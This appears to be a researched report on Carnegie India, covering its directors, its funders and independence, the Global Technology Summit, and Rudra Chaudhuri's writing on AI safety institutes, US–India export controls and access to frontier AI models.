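# Carnegie India: its directors and its work on technology and AI policy

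## Who has led Carnegie India and its technology programme

Carnegie India is a policy research centre in New Delhi that belongs to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank founded in 1910. The Endowment opened the centre in April 2016. Its scholars publish on India's economy, foreign policy and use of technology, and hold meetings for officials, company executives and academics. The largest is the Global Technology Summit, which the centre hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs.

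Carnegie India counts itself part of a network of more than 170 scholars in Asia, Beirut, Brussels, Berlin and Washington, and divides its own work into three programmes. Political Economy deals with economic regulation, public institutions and sectors such as finance and land. Security Studies deals with China, India's borders and the Indo-Pacific. AI belongs to the third, the Technology and Society Program, which covers five areas:

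- data, including privacy, access and transfers across borders
- strategic technologies, meaning semiconductors, space, defence technology and export controls
- emerging technologies, among them biosafety, AI regulation, military AI and access to the computing power that AI requires
- digital public infrastructure
- technology partnerships with other governments, chiefly TRUST, a cooperation scheme that India and the United States announced in February 2025, and the EU-India Trade and Technology Council.

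Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which public bodies and private firms build their services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money instantly between bank accounts. The programme aims to influence policy as well as analyse it. Its aims for digital public infrastructure include "shaping outcomes" on the principles for such systems, drawing up practical plans for building them quickly, and working with the people who build them. Its stated remit on AI also includes efforts to shape regulatory practice.

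### The directors

All three of Carnegie India's directors came to the post as scholars of foreign policy and security, and none as a specialist in technology.

Carnegie India's first director was C. Raja Mohan, a foreign policy analyst who had been a nonresident associate of the Carnegie Endowment since 2012. The Endowment chose him before the centre opened. Igoe interviewed him in January 2016 for *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership* (2016) and noted that the Endowment had not added a branch since Beijing in 2010. According to domain-b's *Carnegie trust opens centre in India* (2016), Mohan had also held posts at the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, and at the National University of Singapore, and had sat on India's National Security Advisory Board.

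A Founders Committee of Indian and international donors supported the creation of Mohan's centre. Naresh Chandra, a former Indian ambassador to the United States, and Frank Wisner, a former American ambassador to India, chaired the committee. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met William J. Burns, then head of the Endowment, and said he hoped the centre would strengthen India's partnership with the United States. The research plan listed the political economy of reform first, then foreign and security policy, and last the role of innovation and technology. The Endowment also promised to train young Indian scholars.

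On 3 July 2018 the Endowment named Rudra Chaudhuri as the next director. Mohan left to run the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore and kept a nonresident fellowship, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India* (2018). Chaudhuri had taught at King's College London since 2009, mostly on South Asian security, and had founded a Diplomatic Academy for South Asia there for the British foreign ministry. He had also written *Forged in Crisis*, a history of relations between India and the United States since 1947, but the announcement described no work on technology.

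Rudra Chaudhuri's staff profile at the Carnegie Endowment lists him in both the security and the technology programmes. It gives his research interests as diplomatic history, security, and the role of emerging technologies and digital public infrastructure in diplomacy and development. India's relations with the United States linked the centre's work on security and technology. In January 2023 the two countries' national security advisers, Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan, launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Carnegie India formed a working group of its own staff on the initiative, which made proposals on semiconductors, space, defence, biotechnology and quantum computing. Chaudhuri also co-wrote an assessment of iCET's record from 2022 to 2025. When the two governments announced TRUST, the working group turned to that instead. Under Chaudhuri's directorship, then,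 the centre approached technology largely as a matter of statecraft.

Chaudhuri probably left around 3 February 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment announced his successor. He was still speaking as director on 11 December 2025, when ANI's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025) quoted him at the Innovation Dialogue, a smaller event in the summit series. The Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) credits Chaudhuri with leading the centre "since 2018" and gives no leaving date, but says someone else would fill in until July.

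Chaudhuri's current employer is also unclear. His profile says he is no longer with Carnegie India but does not name a new job. It lists a visiting senior research fellowship at King's College London, which began in February 2024, and a seat on an advisory board of La Trobe University in Australia, but neither appears to be a full-time post.

For the months in between, the Endowment gave what it called "a leadership role" to Arun K. Singh, a retired diplomat who had been India's ambassador to the United States, France and Israel. Singh already held a nonresident fellowship in the technology programme. The Endowment did not call him acting or interim director, so it is safer not to count him as a fourth director.

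Anit Mukherjee was to take over in July 2026, and Carnegie India now lists him as director. Like Chaudhuri, he came from King's College London, where he was a senior lecturer at the India Institute. He was an Indian army officer before his academic career. He has also worked at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore and the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi. His main book, *The Absent Dialogue* (2019), examines how relations between India's politicians, bureaucrats and soldiers affect the performance of its armed forces. He has also co-edited two volumes on naval strategy.

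It is too early to tell what direction Mukherjee will give the centre. In August 2026 he argued in *A Halting Turn*, a commentary in his own field, that even well-intentioned defence bureaucracies are limited in their ability to carry out far-reaching change (Mukherjee, 2026). The Endowment has wider hopes for the centre. Evan Feigenbaum, its vice president for studies, marked the appointment by pointing first to the export of Indian ideas and platforms, such as digital technologies, and then to the centre's work on security. Because Mukherjee's publications are on military affairs, much of that technology agenda will depend on the programme's staff.

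### The Technology and Society Program

In mid-2026 nobody at Carnegie India held the title of head of the programme. The person nearest to that role was R. K. Misra, a nonresident scholar in Bengaluru. Carnegie India writes on the programme's official page, *Technology and Society*, that Misra "drives" the programme, which could mean setting the research agenda, managing the staff, raising money or some mixture of these. A nonresident scholar is usually an outside affiliate rather than a full-time employee.

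An earlier version of the page, from Chaudhuri's time as director, has the same sentence about Misra. It puts Chaudhuri at the top of the programme's team, which suggests that the director had a large part in running it, though again without a separate title. The centre's current general description names Mukherjee as director but no programme heads.

Below that level the roles are clearer, and turnover is high. Of the thirteen people on the earlier page, four were still listed in mid-2026: Misra, Singh, Konark Bhandari and Tejas Bharadwaj. Bhandari, a fellow who co-wrote the iCET assessment with Chaudhuri, has the most senior title among the programme's resident specialists. Bharadwaj had risen from research analyst to senior research analyst.

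Two of the people no longer on the list, Amlan Mohanty and Shruti Sharma, matter for AI policy. Mohanty led on AI policy from Bengaluru, first as a nonresident research fellow and later as a fellow. He trained as a lawyer and had earlier led Google's public policy and government relations in India on privacy, platforms and responsible AI. His Carnegie India staff profile, *Amlan Mohanty*, shows that he has left the centre and holds a nonresident fellowship at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Sharma was a fellow who worked on biotechnology and public health, and was senior convenor of the Global Technology Summit. The summit's co-convenor, Shatakratu Sahu, was also absent from the mid-2026 list.

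Nobody on that list had Mohanty's brief of leading on AI. The programme's AI work had passed from Mohanty, a former industry lawyer with a decade in technology policy, to a more junior group. Nidhi Singh, an associate fellow, works on data governance, AI and emerging technologies. Shruti Mittal, a research analyst, works on AI governance and semiconductor policy. Adarsh Ranjan, also a research analyst, covers AI, digital transformation and technology partnerships.

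Much of the staff's work is bringing people together. For example, they held a closed-door meeting in New Delhi on India's approach to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Government officials, technology executives, start-up founders and academics attended, and the staff then published a summary and analysis. They also went to meetings on open access to compute organised by technologists in Bengaluru. These meetings give researchers information they could not get from documents, and they depend on staying on good terms with the officials and companies who supply it.

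### Funders and independence

Some of those companies also fund the programme. Carnegie India names 21 supporters, including the Indian businesses of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, Qualcomm, Salesforce, SAP and Walmart. WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Amazon Web Services are listed separately from their owners, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The Indian supporters are Tata Trusts, the software company TCS, the payments company BillDesk, the biotechnology companies Biocon and Syngene, Biocon's founder Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, the investor Mohandas Pai, Nilekani Philanthropies and the National Payments Corporation of India. TCS is the only supporter that was not on the earlier page. The Ministry of External Affairs supports the summit. The page does not give amounts for any of them, so readers cannot tell whether one donor provides most of the money.

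The worry about independence arises because organisations on this list have a stake in the programme's subjects. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have a direct interest in how India regulates data and AI. The programme has also run a series on India's proposed "ex-ante" competition rules, which would impose duties on large digital companies before any harm is proven. The National Payments Corporation operates the Unified Payments Interface, one of the systems the programme promotes as digital public infrastructure. Biocon and Syngene stand to gain from closer ties between the Indian and American biotechnology industries, which the programme has proposed to build through a joint initiative called "Bio-X".

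None of this proves that donors influenced a conclusion. A researcher could favour Bio-X on its merits, and a think tank that studies technology policy will find most of its likely donors in the technology industry. There is also some evidence against donor influence. The programme's earlier page lists a call for India to lead on rewarding people for the data that large technology companies take from them, and an interview in which Anirudh Suri, then a nonresident scholar, asked for more accountability from the same companies. Funders with a veto would probably not have welcomed either. But donors can also influence the choice of topics and guests, which is hard to detect from a list of publications.

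Carnegie India's standing answer to concerns about its funding is a disclaimer at the foot of its announcements that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are those of the authors. A director's call for a particular AI policy is therefore the director's own proposal. But the disclaimer is a weak answer, because it doesn't disclose who chose a paper's subject, who paid for the work or whether a funder saw a draft. Stronger safeguards would be to publish funding amounts, name on each paper any funder with a stake in it, and adopt a written rule against donor review.

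### The presidency of the Carnegie Endowment

The Endowment also changed its leader in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was its tenth president and served for nearly five years. On 15 January the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down in July, so he was still president when he welcomed Mukherjee's appointment in February. He has since moved to an AI company.

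By then, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Cuéllar had also been serving since January 2026 as a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board. For about half a year, he led a think tank whose scholars write on AI regulation while helping to oversee one of the leading AI developers. Anthropic is not among the technology programme's disclosed funders, and Cuéllar held the post personally, with no involvement from the New Delhi staff. Even so, it was a closer tie to the industry than a donation, and the disclaimer about institutional positions does not address it.

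That summer, Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (4 August 2026). He gave up the trusteeship to take the job, which covers the company's policy work and its relations with governments around the world.

Avril Haines now heads the Endowment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment on 11 June, with a start date of 28 September, and its notice for a December event, *A Conversation with Senator Blunt* (2026), lists her as president. Haines studied physics before becoming a lawyer. She was the US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025 and, before that, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Our President*, her recent research at Oxford was on the ethics of how national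 security decisions are made. The Endowment and its Indian centre both gained leaders from the security field within about three months.

Cuéllar, the Endowment's former president, appeared at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit in New Delhi as an officer of Anthropic, on a panel about digital sovereignty. On 3 December 2026, Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) attributed that view to "Anthropic's Cuellar".

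## The Global Technology Summit, 2016 to 2026

The Global Technology Summit is Carnegie India's closest working tie to the Indian government. Its co-host is the Ministry of External Affairs, which runs India's foreign policy. Carnegie India describes the aim on its event page, *Global Technology Summit*, as a "new framework of engagement" that meets the concerns of all sides without holding back innovation. The summit is a two- or three-day conference with public talks and panels, along with invitation-only meetings.

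### How the summit works

The ninth summit, held at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi in April 2025, is the best documented. According to Carnegie India's *GTS Report 2025* (2025), 98 people spoke, more than 180 took part in closed-door sessions and 2,002 attended in person, the most in the summit's history. Participants included ministers, diplomats, company executives, academics and students whom the centre calls Young Ambassadors.

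Eight closed-door sessions ran from 10 to 12 April. Two were "Track 1.5" dialogues between India and the United States, in which officials met executives and outside experts informally, without negotiating for their governments. One dealt with building AI infrastructure in India and the other with the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients. The other six sessions covered nuclear energy, cybersecurity, digital public infrastructure, AI in farming, geopolitics and plans for the AI summit that India was to host. On 9 April, the centre and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, held a private forum for officials and companies from India, Europe and the United States.

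The ministry mainly contributes speakers. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, opened the public sessions, and Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary and the ministry's top civil servant, briefed the private forum. At least fourteen serving Indian ministers and officials spoke in public, including five from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI policy. Government backing probably also helps attract foreign officials. The ambassadors of Germany and the European Union and Australia's high commissioner joined panels.

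Carnegie India names Tata Trusts as the summit's philanthropy partner and eleven companies as "summit partners". One of them, the software company TCS, is Indian. The other ten are Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce and SAP. Most of these companies also fund the technology programme. Carnegie India does not mention any money from the ministry.

All of the eleven sponsors except Qualcomm had at least one employee on the public programme. Large technology companies would belong at such a conference whether or not they paid for it. On the panel about the promise of AI, four of the seven speakers worked for sponsors and a fifth came from EkStep Foundation, one of the summit's "knowledge partners". The other two were Indian and German officials. Although the panel discussed how to regulate AI, it had no speaker from outside government, the sponsors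 and the partner organisations.

### From Bengaluru to New Delhi

The summit began in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, and later moved to the capital.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6–7 December 2016 | Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy |
| Second | 7–8 December 2017 | Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy |
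| Third | 16–18 December 2018 | Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right |
| Ninth | 10–12 April 2025 | New Delhi | Sambhavna (possibilities) |
| Tenth | 2–4 December 2026 | New Delhi | Pravaah (flow) |

The ministry took part from the start, but its formal role in the early years is less certain. Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) describes the first edition as "supported by" the ministry, but Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), apparently a test version of the latest event website, names the ministry as co-host since 2016. The 2016 page is the better evidence for that year. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, spoke at the first edition and called for using technological change to speed up economic development (CIOReview, *Foreign Secretary Dr. S. Jaishankar stresses the need for better engagement*, 2016).

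The summit's mix of diplomats and companies also dates from those years. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) lists a Facebook policy director as chair of a panel on innovation, with speakers from the US Chamber of Commerce, the Israeli consulate and the car-parts maker DENSO. In 2018 a senior official of the ministry gave a keynote, according to Force's *Global Technology Summit held with focus on “Technology and Society”* (2018). Force gives the dates of that summit as 17 to 19 December, a day later than Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018).

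The summit ran every year until 2023. In 2024 the centre held its first Innovation Dialogue instead of a full summit, and the ninth summit followed in April 2025.

The 2016 discussions were about start-ups, regulation and India's place in a connected world, and AI was not in any of the summit's first three themes. By April 2025 it had become a main subject, and eight of the 26 public sessions had AI in their titles. Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of Infosys who led the creation of Aadhaar, argued in a keynote that people judge AI's errors harshly because they intend to trust it with decisions that humans used to make. His test for AI's success in India was a price of "one rupee per inference", meaning one rupee each time a model is run. A panel also discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had performed well on modest resources.

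### The Innovation Dialogue of December 2025

The second Innovation Dialogue, held on 10 and 11 December 2025, was entirely about AI. These dialogues are more technical than the main summit. The Indian government made this one an official pre-summit event of the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted two months later. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025), more than 200 people joined the closed sessions, and over 1,200 followed the public sessions on 11 December in person or online.

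The organisers wanted to move the discussion from what AI might do to what it was already doing for farmers, teachers and health workers. Founders and managers of projects in education, agriculture and women's health explained why promising trials often fail to spread. They blamed government systems more than the models, citing slow procurement, reliance on state-owned data, rigid procedures and too few trained staff. Sunil Wadhwani, a founder of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, estimated that the model is 30 percent of a solution and getting people to use it is the other 70. He also warned that AI was automating entry-level work in law, accounting and coding faster than new jobs were appearing.

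Speakers on the last public panel argued that not every country needs vast computing power, because many uses can run on smaller models or local devices. They said governments should first decide what they want computing power for. But they also wanted countries to treat their own computing capacity as a national priority, since those without it could remain permanent customers of foreign suppliers. This dilemma came up again at the 2026 summit.

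### The tenth edition

The ministry announced the tenth summit on 1 December 2026, the day before it opened. The ministry expected more than 350 speakers and participants from over 20 countries, 10 closed-door sessions and more than 25 public ones, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026). The participant forecast appears to exclude the general audience.

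The theme, Pravaah, refers to the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. The organisers divided the programme into four tracks:

- AI at scale
- strategic technology partnerships
- security and geopolitics
- digital governance and society.

Carnegie India's event notice, also titled *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), emphasizes consolidating partnerships at a time of "de-risking", when countries try to depend less on suppliers they do not trust. The summit was therefore largely about choosing trading partners, although it was named after free movement.

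Jaishankar's speech on 3 December took up the same problem. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) gives the fullest account. Jaishankar argued that governments and a few institutions once controlled the decisive breakthroughs in nuclear science, space and defence. Today, he said, "there's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment", a reference to the first atomic test in 1945 and the first satellite in 1957. Companies sell the new technologies widely, and open-source developers spread them further. Even the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, have used AI to make up for their lack of resources. Each new weapon or tool soon provokes a counter-measure.

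Jaishankar called the result an "unstable equilibrium". He expects the world to settle into this condition, with no country able to shape the international order as tightly as before, but rapid technological change makes it unstable. He concluded that India needs stronger capabilities and trusted partnerships, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Indians must leverage diversity and talent to stay ahead* (2026), he also stressed reliable supply chains.

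The argument is stronger for the use of AI than for its production. A militia can adapt a model that someone else has released, but few companies make the most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export. If every part of the technology spread as easily as open-source software, India would need trusted suppliers much less. Jaishankar's advice therefore makes most sense where technology is still concentrated, and the phrase "unstable equilibrium" understates that concentration.

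The panel on digital sovereignty, held the same day, dealt with that concentration. Digital sovereignty is a country's control over the technology it depends on. The speakers came from Anthropic, IBM India, the data-centre company Nxtra by Airtel, Mozilla and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank. Business Standard reported broad agreement that a country need not build every layer of its technology itself. Kishore Balaji of IBM said a fully sovereign system "may not be possible or even necessary" and defined sovereignty as control and choice. Ashish Arora of Nxtra expected much of India's data-centre growth to serve foreign customers, which would require openness to foreign technology, with tighter rules for sectors such as defence and banking. Linda Griffin of Mozilla was more worried about dependence on suppliers, saying "Closed systems create dependencies; open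 systems create capacity." Griffin wanted governments to consider the cost of switching before they buy.

Cuéllar, speaking for Anthropic, argued that the debate over access to critical technology should not be only about the United States and China, but also wanted democracies to remain among the leaders in AI. Cuéllar accepted that this may sometimes require export controls, because a model that can find flaws in software can also help people exploit them. This security argument is serious but awkward in New Delhi, where participants in the 2025 summit had complained that American controls were holding back AI infrastructure in India. A place in the debate would not guarantee India access to the technology, and in the reported remarks Cuéllar did not specify which countries should face the controls.

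Each company's position was also close to its commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, IBM sells systems that mix domestic and foreign parts, Nxtra rents out data centres and Mozilla develops open-source software.

### Agreements, policies and talk

Before the ninth summit, Carnegie India staff wrote in ThePrint that they were "preoccupied with an outcome-oriented GTS". There is little record of such outcomes. The centre's account of the ninth summit contains many recommendations but mentions no signed agreement, funding commitment or policy that a government adopted because of the event.

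Many of the recommendations, such as closing the gap between technology and policy through "dynamic" regulation, are too general to act on. Few include a responsible ministry or a deadline. The editors also printed the proposals on DeepSeek under the cybersecurity heading, and some of the cybersecurity proposals under the DeepSeek heading.

Two recommendations were specific enough to check. In one, participants in the session on AI infrastructure asked the United States to relax its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to cap exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The announcement came after the session, but there is no evidence that the New Delhi meeting caused it, and chipmakers and several other governments had also opposed the rule.

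Speakers at the nuclear session called for changes to India's liability law, which made suppliers of nuclear equipment wary of the Indian market. They were following government policy, since the government had promised the change in its February 2025 budget, two months before the session. Parliament replaced the law that December.

The Innovation Dialogue has a better claim to influence because it was part of an official process. Its organisers hoped some of its ideas would reach the working groups preparing the AI Impact Summit, and two leaders of those groups, Debjani Ghosh and Saurabh Garg, spoke on the opening public panel. They described plans already under way, including a platform for finding computing power and a collection of successful AI projects. This is evidence that the people drafting the summit's outcomes attended, but not that they changed a draft afterwards.

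The summit seems to spread arguments. Two days after Jaishankar's speech, the Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) recommended that India become a dependable supplier and work with trusted nations at the technological frontier. Jaishankar's message was similar, although he could have found an audience for it elsewhere. Guests also value the contacts. In IANS's *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities* (2026), Stein Brok, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, praised such forums for bringing technologists and policymakers together. On present evidence, the summit is a good place to meet officials and hear their thinking, but only occasionally a plausible source of policy.

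### Access and criticism

That access is valuable to a think tank. In April 2025 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, set out the government's hopes for its AI summit and then discussed them on a panel with France's digital ambassador, a Meta executive and a European specialist on AI rules. Two days earlier, other participants had met in private to suggest what the same summit should do, and few research centres can arrange both kinds of discussion within a week.

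Participants have criticized the Indian government even though it is a co-host. Speakers on the DeepSeek panel said publicly that India should overhaul its national AI mission, fund it properly and remove bureaucratic obstacles. At the private forum, participants complained of opaque regulation and state monopolies. Start-up founders at the Innovation Dialogue were equally frank about problems with public procurement.

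All of this criticism concerns efficiency and economic reform, and most of it supports aims the government already has. Criticism of how the state uses its power over citizens is much harder to find. No public session in April 2025 was about surveillance, internet shutdowns or online censorship. According to Carnegie India's summary, the data protection panel discussed consent, age checks, data retention and the burden on businesses. India's data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies, a power that privacy advocates have criticised, but the summary does not cover it. Speakers criticised other governments more freely, questioning the economic logic of American tariffs and describing a decline in American soft power.

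The format may add to the caution. Chaudhuri, whose centre depended on the ministry as co-host, publicly interviewed Jaishankar. The centre does sometimes give that task to an outsider with less at stake. Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations interviewed the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal.

There is no evidence that the ministry has vetoed a speaker or a subject. The gaps could come from the summit's focus on geopolitics, from the sponsors' interests or from the staff's sense of what would embarrass a partner. Carnegie India could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing who chooses the topics and speakers, and whether the ministry approves the programme.

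## What the directors have said about AI safety, regulation and India's role

Of Carnegie India's three directors, only Rudra Chaudhuri has published much on AI. In 2024 he wrote about what kind of AI safety institute India should build, and by 2026, after leaving the centre, he was writing about how India could get access to the most powerful American models.

### What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of AI models. It tests, ideally before a model's release, whether the model could break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. It also develops testing methods and advises governments. Britain set up the first institute around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries agreed to link such institutes in an international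 network. India attended both summits but was not part of that group.

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) described Britain's AI safety institute as a directorate inside government, the American one as a standards-setting body and Singapore's as part of a research university. None is a regulator. The British and American institutes cannot order a company to withhold a model, and they rely largely on developers to give them access.

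### Chaudhuri's 2024 proposal

Chaudhuri offered "a set of loose thoughts" drawn from conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. He thought the new network might write global standards for AI safety, or at least norms that national regulators would have to consider. China was reportedly also considering an institute.

Chaudhuri found opinion in India split over whether to set up an AI safety institute. Supporters said an institute set up on India's own terms would encourage other developing countries to follow, so that rich countries would not write the norms alone. They also said it could give the government people able to test AI systems, a skill it often lacked. Sceptics feared another bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had views on regulation. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it.

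Chaudhuri wanted India to set up a new body but agreed with the sceptics that it should not copy the existing ones. He traced much of the scepticism to a belief that these institutes essentially made rules. He also reported that Indian negotiators cared at least as much about access to computing power as about risk, which they saw as the main concern of Britain and the United States. Different priorities were a fair reason to want a different design, but fear of regulation was a poor one, because the British and American institutes do not make binding rules. That fear made more sense as a worry that Indian ministries might turn an institute into a regulator.

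Chaudhuri's alternative did not need to be called an institute. It could be based at a leading technology university or at an incubation hub for social projects that brought together industry and academics. It would have a physical site and links to existing groups of AI developers. Technologists from Kenya or Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans on tools for farming, water and health. They would get cheap computing power and could adapt open-source language models using data from India and similar countries. He noted that the government and philanthropic donors had already created such spaces in other fields.

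The new body would not regulate; Chaudhuri left that to the ministries. He compared this with digital public infrastructure, where India had written privacy protections into the software, an approach he called a "third way" between the American and European ones. The comparison is limited because the designers of a payments system know in advance what it should do, so they can make it block a transaction that lacks the user's consent. Developers of a general-purpose language model cannot list everything it might do, which is why institutes test models.

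Chaudhuri's proposal does not include testing, which supporters had given as a reason to have an institute. He wrote only that the new body should meet the safety needs in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the 2023 summit. He did not explain who would examine a dangerous model or how they would get access to one. His centre might have done a lot of good, but it would have been closer to a development laboratory than to a safety institute.

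### The institute that India announced

About four months later, at the end of January 2025, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) is closer to Chaudhuri's in structure than in purpose.

| | Chaudhuri, September 2024 | IndiaAI, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One site with links to existing AI communities | A hub joined by universities, research bodies and companies |
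| Host | A technology university or incubation hub | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme |
| Main work | Uses of AI in farming, water and health | Research on safety, security and trust |
| Data | From India and similar countries | From India |
| Foreign researchers | Welcome from all over the world | No stated role |
| Computing power | Cheap access through the new body | A separate part of the IndiaAI Mission |
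| Regulation | Left to ministries | No stated powers |

The government's version is more clearly a safety institute. When Vaishnaw announced it, the IndiaAI Mission had already picked eight projects on responsible AI and was inviting proposals for more, covering the labelling of AI-generated content, deepfake detection, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and tools for stress-testing AI systems. But the announcement did not mention testing the most advanced foreign models.

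Chaudhuri's essay was probably not the main source of the design. The IndiaAI Mission already existed when he wrote it, and a network of universities is an obvious choice for a government short of specialists.

It is hard to establish what the institute has done since. It has a technical role in the government's November 2025 AI governance guidelines, but there seems to be no public record of it testing a model or issuing a report. In December 2025, the AI Impact Summit's working group on safe and trusted AI met at IIT Madras, an engineering university. IIT Madras' notice for the meeting, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, does not name the institute. This is only weak evidence of inactivity, since the institute works through universities and may leave its name off their events.

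### Adoption before regulation

On the same day as the Madras meeting, Chaudhuri defended India's AI priorities at the Innovation Dialogue in New Delhi. He told ANI that people in the United States and China often discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, while India was more interested in what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students. The phrase "fear-driven regulation" is ANI's summary of his view, not a quotation.

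Chaudhuri expected "some degree of regulation" but did not think the government wanted to regulate AI while the technology was still developing. He was describing official policy and gave no sign of disagreeing with it. Some regulation could increase adoption, however. Farmers can lose a season's income by acting on bad advice, so they might be more willing to rely on a farming chatbot if developers were required to test it in every language it uses.

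Farming was also Chaudhuri's main example. He said that 16 million Indian farmers receive AI-based guidance on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages. ANI names neither the service nor whoever counted the farmers. It is also unclear whether the farmers were only sent text messages or asked questions and acted on the answers, which would be much harder to achieve. Neither would prove that harvests improved. Without the underlying data, the figure is best treated as Chaudhuri's own claim.

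### Chips, export controls and iCET

India's plans for AI depend heavily on American chips. In the same remarks to ANI, Chaudhuri said that India had been unhappy with how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule classified it. He was cautiously optimistic about the replacement the Trump administration was considering. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had just announced large investments in the country, and he argued that India needed a pragmatic system of export controls to become a data-centre hub. All three companies fund Carnegie India's technology programme, though the Indian government also wants easier access to chips.

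Chaudhuri had already studied export controls in his review of iCET, the two countries' earlier technology initiative. In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology*, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) compared the promises Modi and President Biden made in a June 2023 joint statement with the results by October 2024, and concluded that iCET was delivering.

One of their main examples was Micron, an American chipmaker that had begun building a $2.75 billion assembly and testing plant in Gujarat. Micron was paying $825 million, and Indian subsidies covered the rest. Indian officials agreed on the company's tax treatment in less than six months, while comparable agreements can take up to six years.

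On export controls, Chaudhuri and Bhandari found that formal barriers had fallen a long way:

- About 300 Indian organisations were on the US Entity List, which imposes extra licensing requirements, in the late 1990s. By 2024 the number was in single digits.
- Less than 0.5 percent of American exports to India needed a licence under the main rules for commercial goods.
- A 2018 exemption let India receive some controlled goods without a licence, but it covered only about $7.7 million of trade in 2022, against $1.3 billion for other countries.

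The paperwork still deterred Indian companies, especially small ones. The authors therefore proposed government-backed legal help for smaller firms and adding more Indian companies to the American list of pre-approved buyers. That list had ten entries for China and one for India, GE's local business.

The review is less convincing on what iCET itself caused. Its authors conceded that a planned deal to make GE jet engines in India predated the initiative, that many experts thought Micron would have invested anyway, and that officials tend to "pad" joint statements. They had spent two years in meetings with the people running iCET, and likened their method to an anthropologist's participant observation. This gave them details outsiders could not get, but it also meant they were judging an initiative they had taken part in. ThePrint reported that they found iCET successful, but the conclusion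 it quoted was more guarded: "Perhaps it has largely done what it has set out to do".

Chaudhuri continued this work after TRUST replaced iCET in February 2025. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), published that April, discusses a joint roadmap for AI infrastructure. Chaudhuri also wrote the opening chapter of Carnegie India's *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, a collection of policy recommendations on the initiative.

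### The Trusted AI Corridor

Chaudhuri had left Carnegie India by the time he made his next major proposal on AI. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), where he had become a vice president, published it on 18 May 2026, and its American affiliate, ORF America, then republished it.

The occasion was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Anthropic said the model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to a few dozen American organisations so they could repair their systems, and the White House reportedly blocked any wider release. According to Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, the only user outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The institute found in tests that Mythos could exploit software flaws without human help,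 doing work that would take professionals days. India was still negotiating for access.

Chaudhuri expected American allies such as Japan and South Korea to be among the first to get access to the most capable AI models, because many allies already have procedures for handling controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and had obtained waivers for jet engines and drones only after a long effort and a push from the White House. He therefore proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of protocols that the Indian and American governments and the AI companies would agree on, so that Indian businesses and officials could use these models legally.

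The argument rests on India's lack of alternatives to American models. Chaudhuri estimated that comparable Chinese models were seven to eighteen months behind. Because India and China have a disputed border, he thought it almost reckless to let closed Chinese models search Indian systems for weaknesses. Indian developers are happy to build on open-source Chinese models, but many strategists distrust them. India's own models were not yet good enough.

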